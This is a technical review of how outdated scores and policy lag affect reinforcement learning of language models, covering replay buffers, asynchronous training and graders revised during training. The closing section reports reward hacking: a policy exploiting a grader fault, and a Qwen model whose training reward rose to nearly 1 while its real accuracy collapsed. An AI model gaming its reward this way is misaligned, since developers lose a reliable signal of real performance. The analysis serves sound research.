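After a reward change, a large error can also mean that the record is wrong. No source here tests this with a revised reward, so the following example is inferred from the formula. When the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1, the critic still predicts 4 at first. New records have an error of 3 and old ones an error of 0, so prioritised replay favours the new ones and speeds up the correction. Once the prediction drops below 2.5, halfway between the two rewards, the old records have the larger errors and prioritised replay starts to favour them.

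The prediction x settles where the pulls from both sides balance. If w is the old share of the records at T1, and we ignore ε, this happens when

$$w\,(4-x)^{1+\alpha} = (1-w)\,(x-1)^{1+\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.6, one of the settings that Schaul and colleagues used, the learner predicts about 1.6 when old data make up 10% of the buffer, compared with 1.3 under uniform sampling. It changes goals only when the old share falls below about 25%, instead of a third. In a buffer that keeps everything, reaching that point takes three times as long as the training before the change, instead of twice as long.

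Two details of the algorithm weaken the effect. The algorithm updates a record's stored error only when it draws that record, so old records that fitted the old critic perfectly keep a low priority. It may not draw them for a long time, even though their errors would now be large, and a FIFO buffer might delete many of them first.

Schaul and colleagues also correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each update by

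$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where N is now the number of records in the buffer. At β = 1, this cancels the effect of the priorities on the average, so the prediction returns to 1.3 and the threshold to a third. They raise β to 1 only at the end of training, because they expect a small bias to matter little while the policy is still changing. They also note that uncorrected prioritised replay converges to a different solution, and that the error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy. A buffer with two reward versions looks to the critic like one with noisy rewards.

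### Discounting priorities by age

Ma and colleagues found that ordinary prioritised replay fails for language models, and blamed priorities that were out of date. Their fix, FreshPER, multiplies each record's priority by an age discount:

$$p_i = (|r_i| + \epsilon)\, e^{-\Delta_i/\tau},$$

where r is the stored reward, Δ is the record's age in training steps, and τ sets the speed of the discount. They derive the exponential form from the falling effective sample size, on the assumption that policies diverge steadily with the number of updates.

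They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded each method's highest score. The table gives four of their results. The search task requires exact answers to questions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and the other two are grid puzzles. Sokoban scores range from −1 to 3, and the rest are success rates.

| Task | No replay | Prioritised replay | With age discount |
|---|---|---|---|
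| Search questions | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

The best τ depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, a τ of 500 reached 2.30 and a τ of 1,000 reached 1.50, while a τ of 1,500 failed as badly as no discount. On a text version of FrozenLake, 1,000 was best and 500 was worst. Replay helped little on tasks that the model could already do or learned quickly. Ma and colleagues didn't test the age discount without the reward-based priority, so the results don't show how well recency weighting would work alone.

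The rules that scored these tasks stayed the same, so the discount was correcting for policy lag, but we can still calculate how quickly it would reduce the influence of an old reward. At τ = 500, a record's priority halves every τ ln 2 ≈ 347 steps. The chance of drawing the record depends on its priority raised to the power of 0.6, so that chance halves only every 578 steps. If all rewards had the same magnitude, old records would make up less than a third of draws after about 916 steps.

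The sampling correction slows this further because it gives more weight to records that the algorithm rarely draws. With β at 0.4, the setting Ma and colleagues list, a record's influence on training halves every 963 steps, and the old share takes about 1,500 steps to reach a third. They describe raising β to 1 over training, as Schaul and colleagues did. When β reaches 1, the correction cancels the age discount completely, and old records again count as much as new ones. A team that relies on recency to remove an old reward should leave the age discount out of the correction.

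The reward part of the priority causes a different problem. Suppose the developers make the citation rubric stricter, so that padded answers score 0 instead of 1. New padded answers enter the buffer with a priority close to zero, while older ones with a stored score of 1 still have a high priority. At τ = 500, an old answer's priority takes about 1,150 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. When the buffer is full, FreshPER deletes the record with the lowest priority, so it would delete the new answers scored 0 before the old answers still scored 1. The policy trains once on each new answer before it is stored, but replay would mostly reuse the old scores. Nobody has tested this case. Using the size of the advantage instead of the reward might reduce the problem, since an answer scored 0 can then have a high priority.

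### Permanent and recurring changes

The value of old data also depends on whether the old conditions will return. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris studied this with simulated walking robots in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They changed the robots' dynamics (how their bodies respond to their actions) but not the reward.

Their main agent was DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. One version trained on a buffer of up to a million records, and another used only the newest 10,000. A third, called WMAR, kept a more varied long-term selection. In one condition, the robot's motors permanently lost half their strength, and in another, one motor stopped working. In the recurring condition, the loss of strength came and went every 20,000 frames. The table shows the average return over the 90,000 frames after the change, from five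 runs each.

| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 | WMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor broken | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Recurring loss of strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data helped after the permanent changes and hurt in the other two conditions. When nothing was out of date, forgetting older data reduced the return by about a fifth (bottom row). In the recurring condition, the window of 10,000 records covered 20,000 frames, exactly the length of each phase, so at every switch it held only data from the dynamics that had just ended.

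Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on loss of motor strength with separately trained agents to see what made recency work. A reservoir of 10,000 records reached only 128, compared with 220 for the full buffer, so the benefit didn't come from having less data. Emptying the buffer once, at the moment of the change, reached 425, compared with 288 for the sliding window. After the reset, the buffer could grow again, while the window kept discarding good data. But when the old dynamics kept returning, the single reset also did much worse than the full buffer, reaching 312 compared with 487.

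They also tried lowering the weight of records that the current model predicts badly, roughly the opposite of prioritised replay. This did about as well as using the full buffer, so prediction error didn't identify the outdated records. This is plausible, since a model that has trained mostly on old data predicts old data well.

The results were less consistent with other agents. Both findings held for a second simulated robot, a running cheetah. With TD-MPC2, a different learning algorithm, recency weighting lowered the score by 123 points under recurring changes but raised it by only 8 ± 15 after a motor broke. TD-MPC2 was still scoring about 800 with the full buffer, so it had little room to improve.

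### How large must a change be?

Small changes didn't justify forgetting. When the motors kept 60% of their strength, the recent window was worse than the full buffer by 154 points, and at 50% it was better by 68. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which the learner estimates one number from noisy observations. Old observations are off by M, and every observation has noise of size σ. Using the newest w records out of N gives a smaller error than using them all when M is greater than

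$$M^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w - 1/N}{\rho^2 - \rho_w^2}},$$

where ρ is the old share of the whole buffer and ρ_w is the old share of the window.

The same formula applies to a revised reward if the quantity being estimated is an average score. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader has a pass rate near 50%, so that σ is about 0.5, and the buffer holds a million scores, of which only the newest 10,000 are current. Dropping the old scores gives a better estimate of the overall pass rate if the revision moved that rate by more than 0.005. If the revision instead affects only one kind of response that makes up a thousandth of the data, the newest 10,000 scores include about 10 examples of it and the whole buffer includes about 1,000. Keeping the old scores then gives a better estimate of the pass rate for that kind of response, unless the revision moved it by more than about 0.16. These thresholds are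 only a rough guide because a network shares what it learns across responses.

### Using what the developers know

A robot has to detect that its motors have weakened. Yang and colleagues' program detected the permanent loss of strength within three episodes in all five runs, but then selected the better buffer in only three. Developers who revise a grader already know when they changed it, and if each record stores its reward version, they also know which scores are out of date. They can delete those scores once instead of running a permanent recency rule that uses age to guess which ones are stale.

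Version labels also help when a revision doesn't last. If the developers withdraw a new rubric after a week and return to the old one, the scores from before that week are correct again, but an age rule would favour the newer scores from the withdrawn rubric. A team that had set the old scores aside without erasing them could put them back.

A single deletion works well only if the agent can collect replacements. The walking robot could, because it was still free to practise everything after the change. PlaNet and DreamerV2 couldn't collect them in Phase 2 of the LoCA test, so clearing their buffers erased what they had learned about the rest of the map. Developers can avoid some of this loss by deleting only the scores that the revision could have affected. For example, if they fix how a checker compares fractions and decimals, they can keep the scores of whole-number answers.

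If an agent has a world model, blanking only the score wastes less data than deleting the whole record, because the agent can still use the rest to learn how the environment behaves. A language model trained by policy gradient can't learn from an unscored response, because the score determines the direction and size of the update. In this case, blanking the score amounts to deleting the response, and the team has to generate a new rollout or grade the old one again.

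## How old are rollouts and their scores in language-model training?

A team can train on outdated scores even if it keeps no replay buffer. Many large runs generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so a finished response may wait through several updates before the policy trains on it. If the grader changes during that wait, the response still has its old score.

Teams accept this delay because it makes training faster. In a synchronous system, training can't start until the slowest response in the batch is finished, and much of the hardware sits idle. An asynchronous system generates responses and trains at the same time. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. Each update took 546 seconds synchronously and 219 seconds asynchronously.

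*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to A3C (2016) and IMPALA (2018), which trained conventional agents with many workers running in parallel. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) was among the works that later applied it to language models, reusing off-policy data to raise throughput.

### One response through an asynchronous system

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits a response's policy lag into the part that builds up while the model is writing the response and the part that builds up afterwards.

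1. **Generation.** The model writes 500 tokens with version 100. New weights arrive partway through, so it writes the next 300 tokens with version 101 and the last 200 with version 103. The system records the version and the log probability of every token.
2. **Scoring.** The response ends while the trainer is at version 103, and the grader scores it.
3. **Waiting.** The response enters a pool of finished responses. The trainer makes five more updates using other data.
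4. **Training.** The trainer, now at version 108, draws the response from the pool and trains on it.

Each token's policy version is fixed when the model writes the token, and the reward version is fixed later, when the grader scores the response. If the developers revise the grader while the trainer is at version 102, the new grader scores this response, although an earlier policy wrote the first 800 tokens. If they revise the grader at version 105, the response has a reward lag of 1 by the time the policy trains on it.

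Li and colleagues define the policy lag of a whole response as the average over its tokens. If v̄ is the average of the version numbers that wrote the tokens, c is the trainer's version when the response ends, and j is its version when it trains on the response, then

$$\text{policy lag}=j-\bar v=(c-\bar v)+(j-c).$$

They call the two terms on the right generation staleness and waiting staleness. In the example, generation staleness is (500 × 3 + 300 × 2 + 200 × 0)/1,000 = 2.1 and waiting staleness is 5, so the policy lag is 7.1.

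When the grader scores each response at completion, the score's age in updates equals the waiting staleness and does not include generation staleness. A long response that calls several tools might therefore have a large policy lag but a nearly new score, while a short response that sat in the pool comes from an old policy and has an old score.

Li and colleagues found that waiting staleness can keep rising when the system finishes responses faster than the trainer can use them. This happened in a run with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The pool filled up and waiting staleness rose, while generation staleness stayed roughly level. Their method, PACE, discards some of the surplus. If the pool holds 300 responses and the target is 240, PACE calculates a rejection rate of one fifth, then smooths that rate over recent updates.

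PACE decides which responses to reject by adding the full waiting staleness to a discounted generation staleness. The discount is larger when the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the part of the response already generated. Without the discount, the rule would tend to reject responses to hard problems, because they take longer to generate. PACE targets policy lag, but in a system that scores responses at completion it should also remove many of the oldest scores, since those belong to the responses that have waited longest.

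A system could instead score each response just before training on it, which would keep the reward lag at zero. But a slow judge model could then delay training, and the system couldn't use scores to choose which of the waiting responses to train on.

Group-based methods such as GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response to the prompt has finished, so, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the slowest response determines how long the others wait. If the system scores each response as it finishes and the grader changes during the wait, the group ends up with scores from two versions of the grader. Scoring the whole group at the end avoids this.

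### What the importance ratio leaves unchanged

Most methods for asynchronous training correct policy lag with the importance ratio. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, write the average update in a form that shows where the ratio and the score each enter:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

Here |y| is the length of the response, and the gradient in the middle is the direction that makes token y_t more probable. The weight w_t is the importance ratio, usually with a limit on its size. The score enters only through Â_t, the estimated advantage.

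For example, a padded answer might have earned 1 under the old citation rubric but would earn 0 under the new one. With a baseline of 0.5, its stored advantage is +0.5, while a current score would make it −0.5. If the policy has changed a little since it wrote the answer, the ratio of a token's current probability to its old one might be 0.9. The update then raises that token's probability with a weight of 0.45 when it should lower it with the same weight. The ratio can change the size of the update but can't reverse its direction, because a ratio of probabilities is never negative.

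Limits on the ratio don't help either. COPC, the method of Hu and colleagues, ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.28, but it would keep the token in this example. In general, such a filter keeps the responses that the current policy is still likely to write, regardless of which grader scored them.

Hu and colleagues use the term "advantage staleness" to refer to old continuations, not old scores. Suppose the old policy went on to solve a problem 40% of the time from a given point, and the current policy would solve it 60% of the time. A critic trained on the old responses predicts 0.4 there, so a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.6 instead of 0.4, and a wrong one gets −0.4 instead of −0.6. Averaged over the current policy's continuations, the advantage is +0.2, although it should be zero.

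Zhao and colleagues proved that ordinary training on stale responses drives the critic toward the old policy's values. They also measured the resulting gap, which was largest near the start of a response, where the most text is still to come.

V-trace, the correction that IMPALA introduced, caps each token's ratio and multiplies the capped ratios of successive tokens. In a long response, this product can shrink to almost zero. If the capped ratios average 0.99, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004, so the final score barely affects the critic's target at the start of the response. BRACE stops multiplying after 100 tokens, which leaves a factor of about 0.37 in this example. COPC multiplies each step's prediction error only by that step's clipped ratio.

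Zhao and colleagues argue from this that V-trace doesn't carry over to language models. But Hu and colleagues got slightly better averages with V-trace than with PPO, a standard algorithm that also uses a critic. V-trace averaged 45.4% against PPO's 43.6% on mathematics, and 37.8% against 37.4% on search questions. So V-trace may have some use in this setting, even if it is weak.

All three corrections use the recorded score unchanged. They adjust how much it counts at each token and how the critic accounts for old continuations.

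### What does a lag limit of eight updates allow?

A limit on policy lag also limits the age of scores, because a response can't be scored before the model begins to write it. In the example below, the grader scores each response when it is complete, and the model never trains on a response with a policy lag above eight.

Suppose the developers replace the grader when the trainer reaches version 100. The new grader scores every response that finishes from then on. The last responses scored by the old grader finished at version 99, and the limit allows the trainer to use them through update 107. Old scores can therefore affect eight updates after the replacement, from 100 to 107.

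The amount of old data in those eight updates depends on the pool. If each batch is spread evenly over the possible ages, old scores make up 8/9 of the batch at update 100, 7/9 at update 101, and so on down to 1/9 at update 107, for a total of four full batches. If every response waits exactly eight updates, all eight batches contain only old scores. In a run of 300 updates, the old scores left by one replacement therefore make up between 1.3% and 2.7% of the training data.

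If the grader instead changes at every update, as it might when a reward model trains alongside the policy, the batch at update 100 can contain scores from up to nine reward versions, 92 through 100. If ages are spread evenly, only a ninth of the scores are current, and the average score is four versions old. The policy trains on a moving average of recent rewards, and the delay lasts as long as the grader keeps changing.

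| Grader revised | Updates that can include old scores | Most reward versions in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Once in the run | 8 | 2 |
| Every 50 updates | 8 in every 50 | 2 |
| Every 4 updates | All | 3 |
| Every update | All | 9 |

A setting of eight in a configuration file doesn't always guarantee these figures. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a threshold of eight controls how much unfinished and unused work the system may accumulate, but a single response can exceed it.

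Lag can also be counted in different units. In the largest run, the system sent out new weights once per trainer iteration, and each iteration contained four updates, so a lag of eight iterations would be 32 updates. A developer who wants to know how old the scores are would do better to store a time and a grader version with each score than to infer its age from the lag limit.

### How a replay buffer lengthens this

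A replay buffer keeps old scores in use much longer. Suppose every response enters a FIFO buffer of 51,200 responses after its first use, and each update adds 512 new ones. A response then stays for another 100 updates. After the replacement at version 100, the last response with an old score is first used at update 107 and can be replayed until update 207. The replacement now affects up to 108 updates instead of eight. If the grader changed at every update, a batch could include up to 109 reward versions.

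Heavier use of replay keeps old scores in use even longer. If half of each batch of 512 comes from the buffer, the run has to generate only 256 new responses per update. This saves a lot of generation compute, but a buffer of the same size then takes 200 updates to turn over. The age limits and age discounts in some replay methods would shorten the time old scores stay in use, whether or not the methods were designed with graders in mind.

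When the grader is fixed, replay can also help a language model learn from hard prompts. If every response to a prompt fails, all the scores are equal, every group-relative advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Li and colleagues describe ARPO, which mixes replayed responses with fresh ones so that fewer groups have all-equal scores. They also mention RePO, which selects past responses by their recency and reward.

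Suppose four fresh responses score 0 and the system adds an old one that scored 1. The average is 0.2, so the old response gets an advantage of +0.8 and each fresh one gets −0.2. With a fixed answer checker, this gives the model an example of success that the fresh responses lack. But if the 1 came from a rubric that the developers have since tightened, the old response might fail the current rubric, and replay would still teach the model to copy it.

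Policy lag can ruin a long replay before the grader becomes a problem. This happened when Sheng and colleagues replayed a whole training run.

### How much policy lag does training tolerate?

Without special correction, a lag of even a few updates slows learning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and varied the maximum lag they allowed, up to eight updates. The model improved more slowly over the first 400 updates when the limit was larger, and the slowdown was clearest at eight.

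Xu and colleagues saw worse results when they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with ordinary GRPO at lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32. The run without lag stayed stable, but reward and accuracy collapsed after about 220 updates with a lag of 8, about 150 with a lag of 16, and about 130 with a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

Their explanation concerns the direction of successive updates, which they compared by measuring the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before. This similarity is 0 when the two gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. It stayed near zero without lag, but with lag it grew large and erratic before the collapse. In the run with a lag of 16, it began to rise around update 80, about 70 updates before the reward fell.

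A toy problem shows how a delay can do this. The goal is to bring a number x to 0, and each update subtracts η times the value x had some updates earlier. With no delay, x settles at 0 for any positive η below 2. With a delay of 8 updates, η must be below about 0.18, and the limit falls to about 0.095 for a delay of 16 and 0.048 for a delay of 32. Above these limits, the updates follow a direction that was right some time ago, so x overshoots 0 and then overshoots further on the way back. Training on stale rollouts is more complicated, since the importance ratio removes part of the delay. But Xu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every lag, and the toy problem suggests that training could tolerate more lag with a lower one.

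GAC, the remedy Xu and colleagues propose, adjusts each update according to the absolute similarity between the current gradient and the previous one. If the similarity is at most 0.05, GAC leaves the update unchanged. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that runs along the previous one, so at a similarity of 0.2 that part keeps a quarter of its length. At 0.3 or above, it skips the update. With GAC at a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 53.8% for training without lag and 48.0% for GRPO at the same lag. Results for three other models were similar. For a lag of 32, Xu and colleagues report only training rewards, which stayed stable.

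PACE reached a similar result by discarding data. With a threshold of eight, unfiltered asynchronous training of Qwen3-8B averaged 36.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 41.3% for PACE and 41.1% for synchronous training. PACE took about 28 seconds per update, while synchronous training took 97.

The largest lags come from the two methods that correct the critic. Zhao and colleagues varied the lag from 5 to 50, apparently on their mathematics task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The score was 0.39 at a lag of 5, 0.35 at 10, and between 0.29 and 0.31 from 15 to 50. Training remained stable throughout, but the score was already about a quarter lower at a lag of 15 than at 5.

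Hu and colleagues report no such loss. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems using a code interpreter, at lags from 8 to 64. Its final accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition was about the same at every lag, though they show this only as curves, without exact values. On their search task, where the largest lag was 14, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, but COPC didn't. A version of COPC without the correction for old continuations also got sharply worse late in the run, which suggests that this correction accounts for much of COPC's stability.

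| Method | Policy lag | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, tested by Xu and colleagues | 8, 16, 32 | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Collapse after about 220, 150 and 130 updates |
| GAC, Xu and colleagues | 16 | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 53.7%, against 53.8% without lag |
| PACE, Li and colleagues | Threshold of 8 | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 41.3%, against 41.1% for synchronous training |
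| BRACE, Zhao and colleagues | 5 to 50 | Qwen2.5-7B, apparently mathematics | Score falls from 0.39 to about 0.30 |
| COPC, Hu and colleagues | 8 to 64 | Qwen3-4B, mathematics with code | Similar final accuracy at every lag |

### Why these lags are hard to compare

The table's second column gives a fixed lag for Xu and colleagues but a maximum lag for Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, so it doesn't show that COPC tolerates four times as much lag as GAC. If lags are spread evenly from zero to a maximum of 8, the average is 4. This difference may partly explain why uncorrected training collapsed at a lag of 8 in one paper and only slowed down in another, although the models and clipping rules also differed.

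The amount of training in one update also varies. All four papers use a peak learning rate of one millionth for the policy, but Li and colleagues train on 144 responses per update in their main mathematics runs, and Hu and colleagues train on 512. Xu and colleagues use a batch size of 256 with eight responses per prompt, which makes 2,048 responses per update if the batch size counts prompts. In that case, a lag of 16 updates in their runs covers as many responses as a lag of 64 updates in Hu and colleagues' runs, 32,768.

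Some comparisons within a single paper also need care. In an experiment with a code interpreter, Li and colleagues report averages of 47.9% for PACE, 29.2% for unfiltered asynchronous training and 45.1% for synchronous training. But the PACE run had four GPUs for generating responses and the unfiltered run had two, so the filter may not explain the whole gap between them. The synchronous run also had some lag because it made four updates on each batch, so the last one used responses from a policy three updates old.

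The choice of checkpoint also matters. Li and colleagues report each method's results at the point within 300 updates where its average over the six tests was highest. This favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates and hides any later collapse. Zhao and colleagues compare all methods at the same update, which is stricter, but they ran the competing methods with their published settings and didn't tune them for the lags in question. Hu and colleagues swept the two main settings of COPC on AIME 2025, which is also one of their five mathematics tests.

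None of the main accuracy tables reports the spread over repeated runs, so the difference between 53.7% and 53.8% for GAC, or between 41.3% and 41.1% for PACE, can't show which method is better. The large effects are more trustworthy, especially the collapse of uncorrected GRPO, which comes sooner as the lag grows. The lag at which any method stops working probably depends on the model, batch size and learning rate, so a team would have to measure it in its own system.

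### What the graders did in these experiments

Most of these runs used a grader with fixed rules, and none of the four papers describes revising a grader during training. Xu and colleagues used mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. Li and colleagues also used an answer checker, and they penalized responses that came close to the length limit. Hu and colleagues gave 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 otherwise. On search questions, they gave 2.0 for a correct answer after a search, 1.1 for a correct answer without one, and a negative score for a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues graded three of their tasks with rules and the fourth with a language model.

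With a fixed scoring rule, the age of a score makes no difference. A response that waited 64 updates would get the same score if the checker ran again. The judge model could score it differently the second time, but that difference would be noise and wouldn't grow with the wait. The results for COPC at 64 and BRACE at 50 therefore measure the effects of policy lag. They aren't evidence that training would work with scores from 64 grader revisions ago.

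Measuring reward lag would take a different experiment. One could revise the grader halfway through a run and continue twice from the same checkpoint. In one continuation, each response would keep the score it got at completion, and in the other, the new grader would rescore it just before training. At the revision, both runs would have the same responses and the same policy lag, so only the scores would differ. But with a lag limit of eight, the scores could differ in at most eight updates, and the effect of a single revision might be smaller than the variation between two runs with the same setup. The effect should be easier to detect with a grader that changes every few updates, or with a replay buffer that keeps old scores for a hundred updates.

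## What happens when a language model's grader changes during training?

Several recent training methods revise the grader at every step. A reward model is trained on one set of responses, but the policy soon produces responses unlike them. A rubric stops being useful once every response satisfies it, because equal scores give no group-relative advantage. These methods score each response and train on it in the same step, so they have almost no reward lag. Adding a replay buffer or asynchronous generation would bring the lag back.

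### Five graders that change at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model alongside a policy that solves mathematics problems. At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and the reward model scores them using a reference answer. The policy trains on these scores before the reward model is updated. To update the reward model, a rule-based checker picks out a correct response, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered copy, and then scores the next batch.

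*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCER, in which the policy writes part of its own grader. The policy answers a question several times and then, under a different prompt, writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate, frozen model checks which responses meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if some responses meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or minus 1 for a wrong one, plus a reasoning score between 0 and 1. Only the reasoning score changes as the criteria change.

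Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, add two small sets of trainable weights to one base model, one for answering medical questions and one for writing rubrics. At each step, the model writes four answers to a question and N sets of criteria for it. A judge model scores every answer against every set, and answer i receives the average

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{ij},$$

where S_ij is the answer's points under set j divided by the most it could have earned. Both sets of weights then update. Training passes through the 4,000 questions once, so no question comes back later with newer rubrics. Earlier methods, according to Ding and colleagues, often revised their rubrics only once per pass through the data.

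R2M's reward model reads the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside its network as it processes a response, as well as the text. In Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the reward model's scoring layer and the module that reads the hidden states update after the policy has trained on each batch. The weight on the text alone also falls on a schedule,

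$$\omega(t)=\max\left(\tfrac12\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}+\tfrac12,\ \Omega\right),$$

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and Ω is a minimum. The weight is 1 at the start and 0.5 halfway through, unless the minimum is higher. A response's score therefore depends on the policy checkpoint and the training step as well as on the reward model's own parameters. To rescore a stored response, a team would have to run the current policy over it first.

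SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scores each group of responses with the current reward model and uses those scores to update that model. It then rescores the same groups with the updated model before the policy trains on them. Without the rescoring, every score would have a reward lag of 1.

| Method | When the grader changes | Scores the policy trains on | Responses stored for later steps? | Rescored before the policy trains? |
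|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Every step, after the policy update | From the current reward model | Not stated | No |
| RLCER | New rubrics every step | From that step's rubrics | Not stated | No |
| EvoRubrics | New rubrics every step | From all of that step's rubric sets | Not stated | No |
| R2M | Every step, after the policy update | From the reward model before its update | Not stated | No, only for the reward model's own training |
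| SAVE | Every step, before the policy update | From the updated reward model | Not stated | Yes |

None of the five algorithms includes a step that retrieves responses from an earlier batch. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different method from EvoRubrics, keeps a base rubric and a memory pool of selected criteria from earlier iterations, but not old responses. Keeping these criteria doesn't create reward lag, because they remain part of the current grader, which applies them to new responses.

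### How much do the scores change?

Old scores may do no harm if a revision adds the same amount to every score, but a revision that changes which response ranks higher is more serious. R2M's revisions did change rankings. With Llama 3 as the policy, the original reward model ranked the preferred response higher in 72.3% of test pairs, and the updated one did so in 78.6%, so the ranking must have changed in at least 6.3% of pairs. Those changes built up over a whole run, so the change from one step to the next must be much smaller.

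Cooper's reward model seems to have changed less. Its accuracy on a test of answer checking stayed near 89.7% throughout training, fluctuating by less than half a percentage point. Its verdicts on individual answers could still have changed, if new mistakes replaced old ones.

The types of criteria in a rubric can also change. In *EvoLM* (2026), the share of criteria that are only a label fell from 21.9% before training to 0.3% after, while the share that name a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For mathematics, the trained rubrics put 80% of the weight on a single criterion that contains the expected answer. A careful solution with an error in its last line might therefore score well under the early rubrics but badly under the later ones.

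The direction of the change also varies. In RLCER, the policy's reasoning score fell during training even as its accuracy improved, because the rubrics became harder to satisfy, so an old score would tend to be too high by current standards. When Sheng, Ma and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for writing good rubrics, the reasoning score rose instead. R2M's updated reward model gave higher scores than the frozen one, so its old scores might be too low. Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher scores come from a training term that widens the gaps between responses, though better responses could also explain part of the increase.

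### When one group contains two versions

Suppose a prompt has four equally good responses, and the current grader would give each one 0.5. Two of them still have scores of 0.8 from an older version that graded higher. The group's mean score is 0.65 and its standard deviation is 0.15.

| Response | Grader | Score | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Old | 0.8 | +0.15 | +1 |
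| Second | Old | 0.8 | +0.15 | +1 |
| Third | Current | 0.5 | −0.15 | −1 |
| Fourth | Current | 0.5 | −0.15 | −1 |

Training makes the first two responses more probable and the last two less probable, although they differ only in when they were scored.

More generally, suppose the old version adds c to every score and scored a share p of an otherwise equal group. The old responses get an advantage of c(1 − p), the others get −cp, and the standard deviation is c√(p(1 − p)). After division, the advantages are

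$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad\text{for the old scores and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \quad\text{for the new ones.}$$

The offset c cancels, so an offset of 0.01 distorts the advantages as much as an offset of 0.3, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many programs add to the denominator. The fewer responses in a group have old scores, the larger the advantage each of them gets. In a group of 16, the size Cooper uses, a single response with an old score gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.9, while each of the others gets about −0.26.

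This effect is smaller when the responses really differ in quality. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, an offset of 0.01 hardly matters. RLOO, a related algorithm that R2M and SAVE also use, subtracts the mean score of the other responses and in its basic form doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the four-response example it gives +0.2 and −0.2, and a smaller offset would have a proportionally smaller effect.

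Noise in the scores causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues point out that when noise exceeds the true differences within a group, GRPO may reinforce some responses at random. Much of this effect averages out because the noise favours different responses each time. An offset between grader versions doesn't average out, because it always favours responses scored by the same version. The older scores usually belong to an older policy's responses, so training pulls the policy back toward its earlier behaviour if the old grader gave higher scores, and pushes it away from that behaviour if the old grader gave lower ones.

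If one version of the grader scores the whole group, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the advantages. The next table shows scores for three responses, with advantages (before division) in brackets.

| Response | Old version | New version adds 0.3 | New version reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (+0.2) | 0.9 (+0.2) | 0.2 (−0.2) |
| B | 0.4 (0) | 0.7 (0) | 0.4 (0) |
| C | 0.2 (−0.2) | 0.5 (−0.2) | 0.6 (+0.2) |

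With the added 0.3, training on the old scores gives the same update as training on the new ones. With the reversed ranking, the old scores push the policy toward A and away from C, while the new scores would do the opposite. Keeping groups whole therefore protects against a shift in scale but not a change in ranking.

A reward model's scores can easily shift between versions, because training on comparisons doesn't fix their overall level. If the two responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, one prompt's scores might rise by 0.3 while another's fall by 0.1. Subtracting the mean score of each prompt's group of responses removes both shifts.

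An algorithm with a critic doesn't have this protection, because the critic's predictions stay on the old scale until it catches up.

### After a developer repairs the grader

A repair differs from these gradual revisions because the developers know that some of the old scores are wrong. For example, a developer may fix a fault in the grader that the policy has learned to exploit. New rollouts that use the exploit then get low scores, but stored ones keep their high scores until someone rescores or removes them.

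A run can produce many exploits before anyone notices. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a fixed reward model. Around step 120, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 began to collapse while its average training reward climbed to nearly 1. By the final evaluation, its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training and 58.1% when Cooper updated the reward model during training. If the researchers had kept a replay buffer and repaired the fixed reward model at that point, the buffer would have contained many wrong answers with scores near 1.

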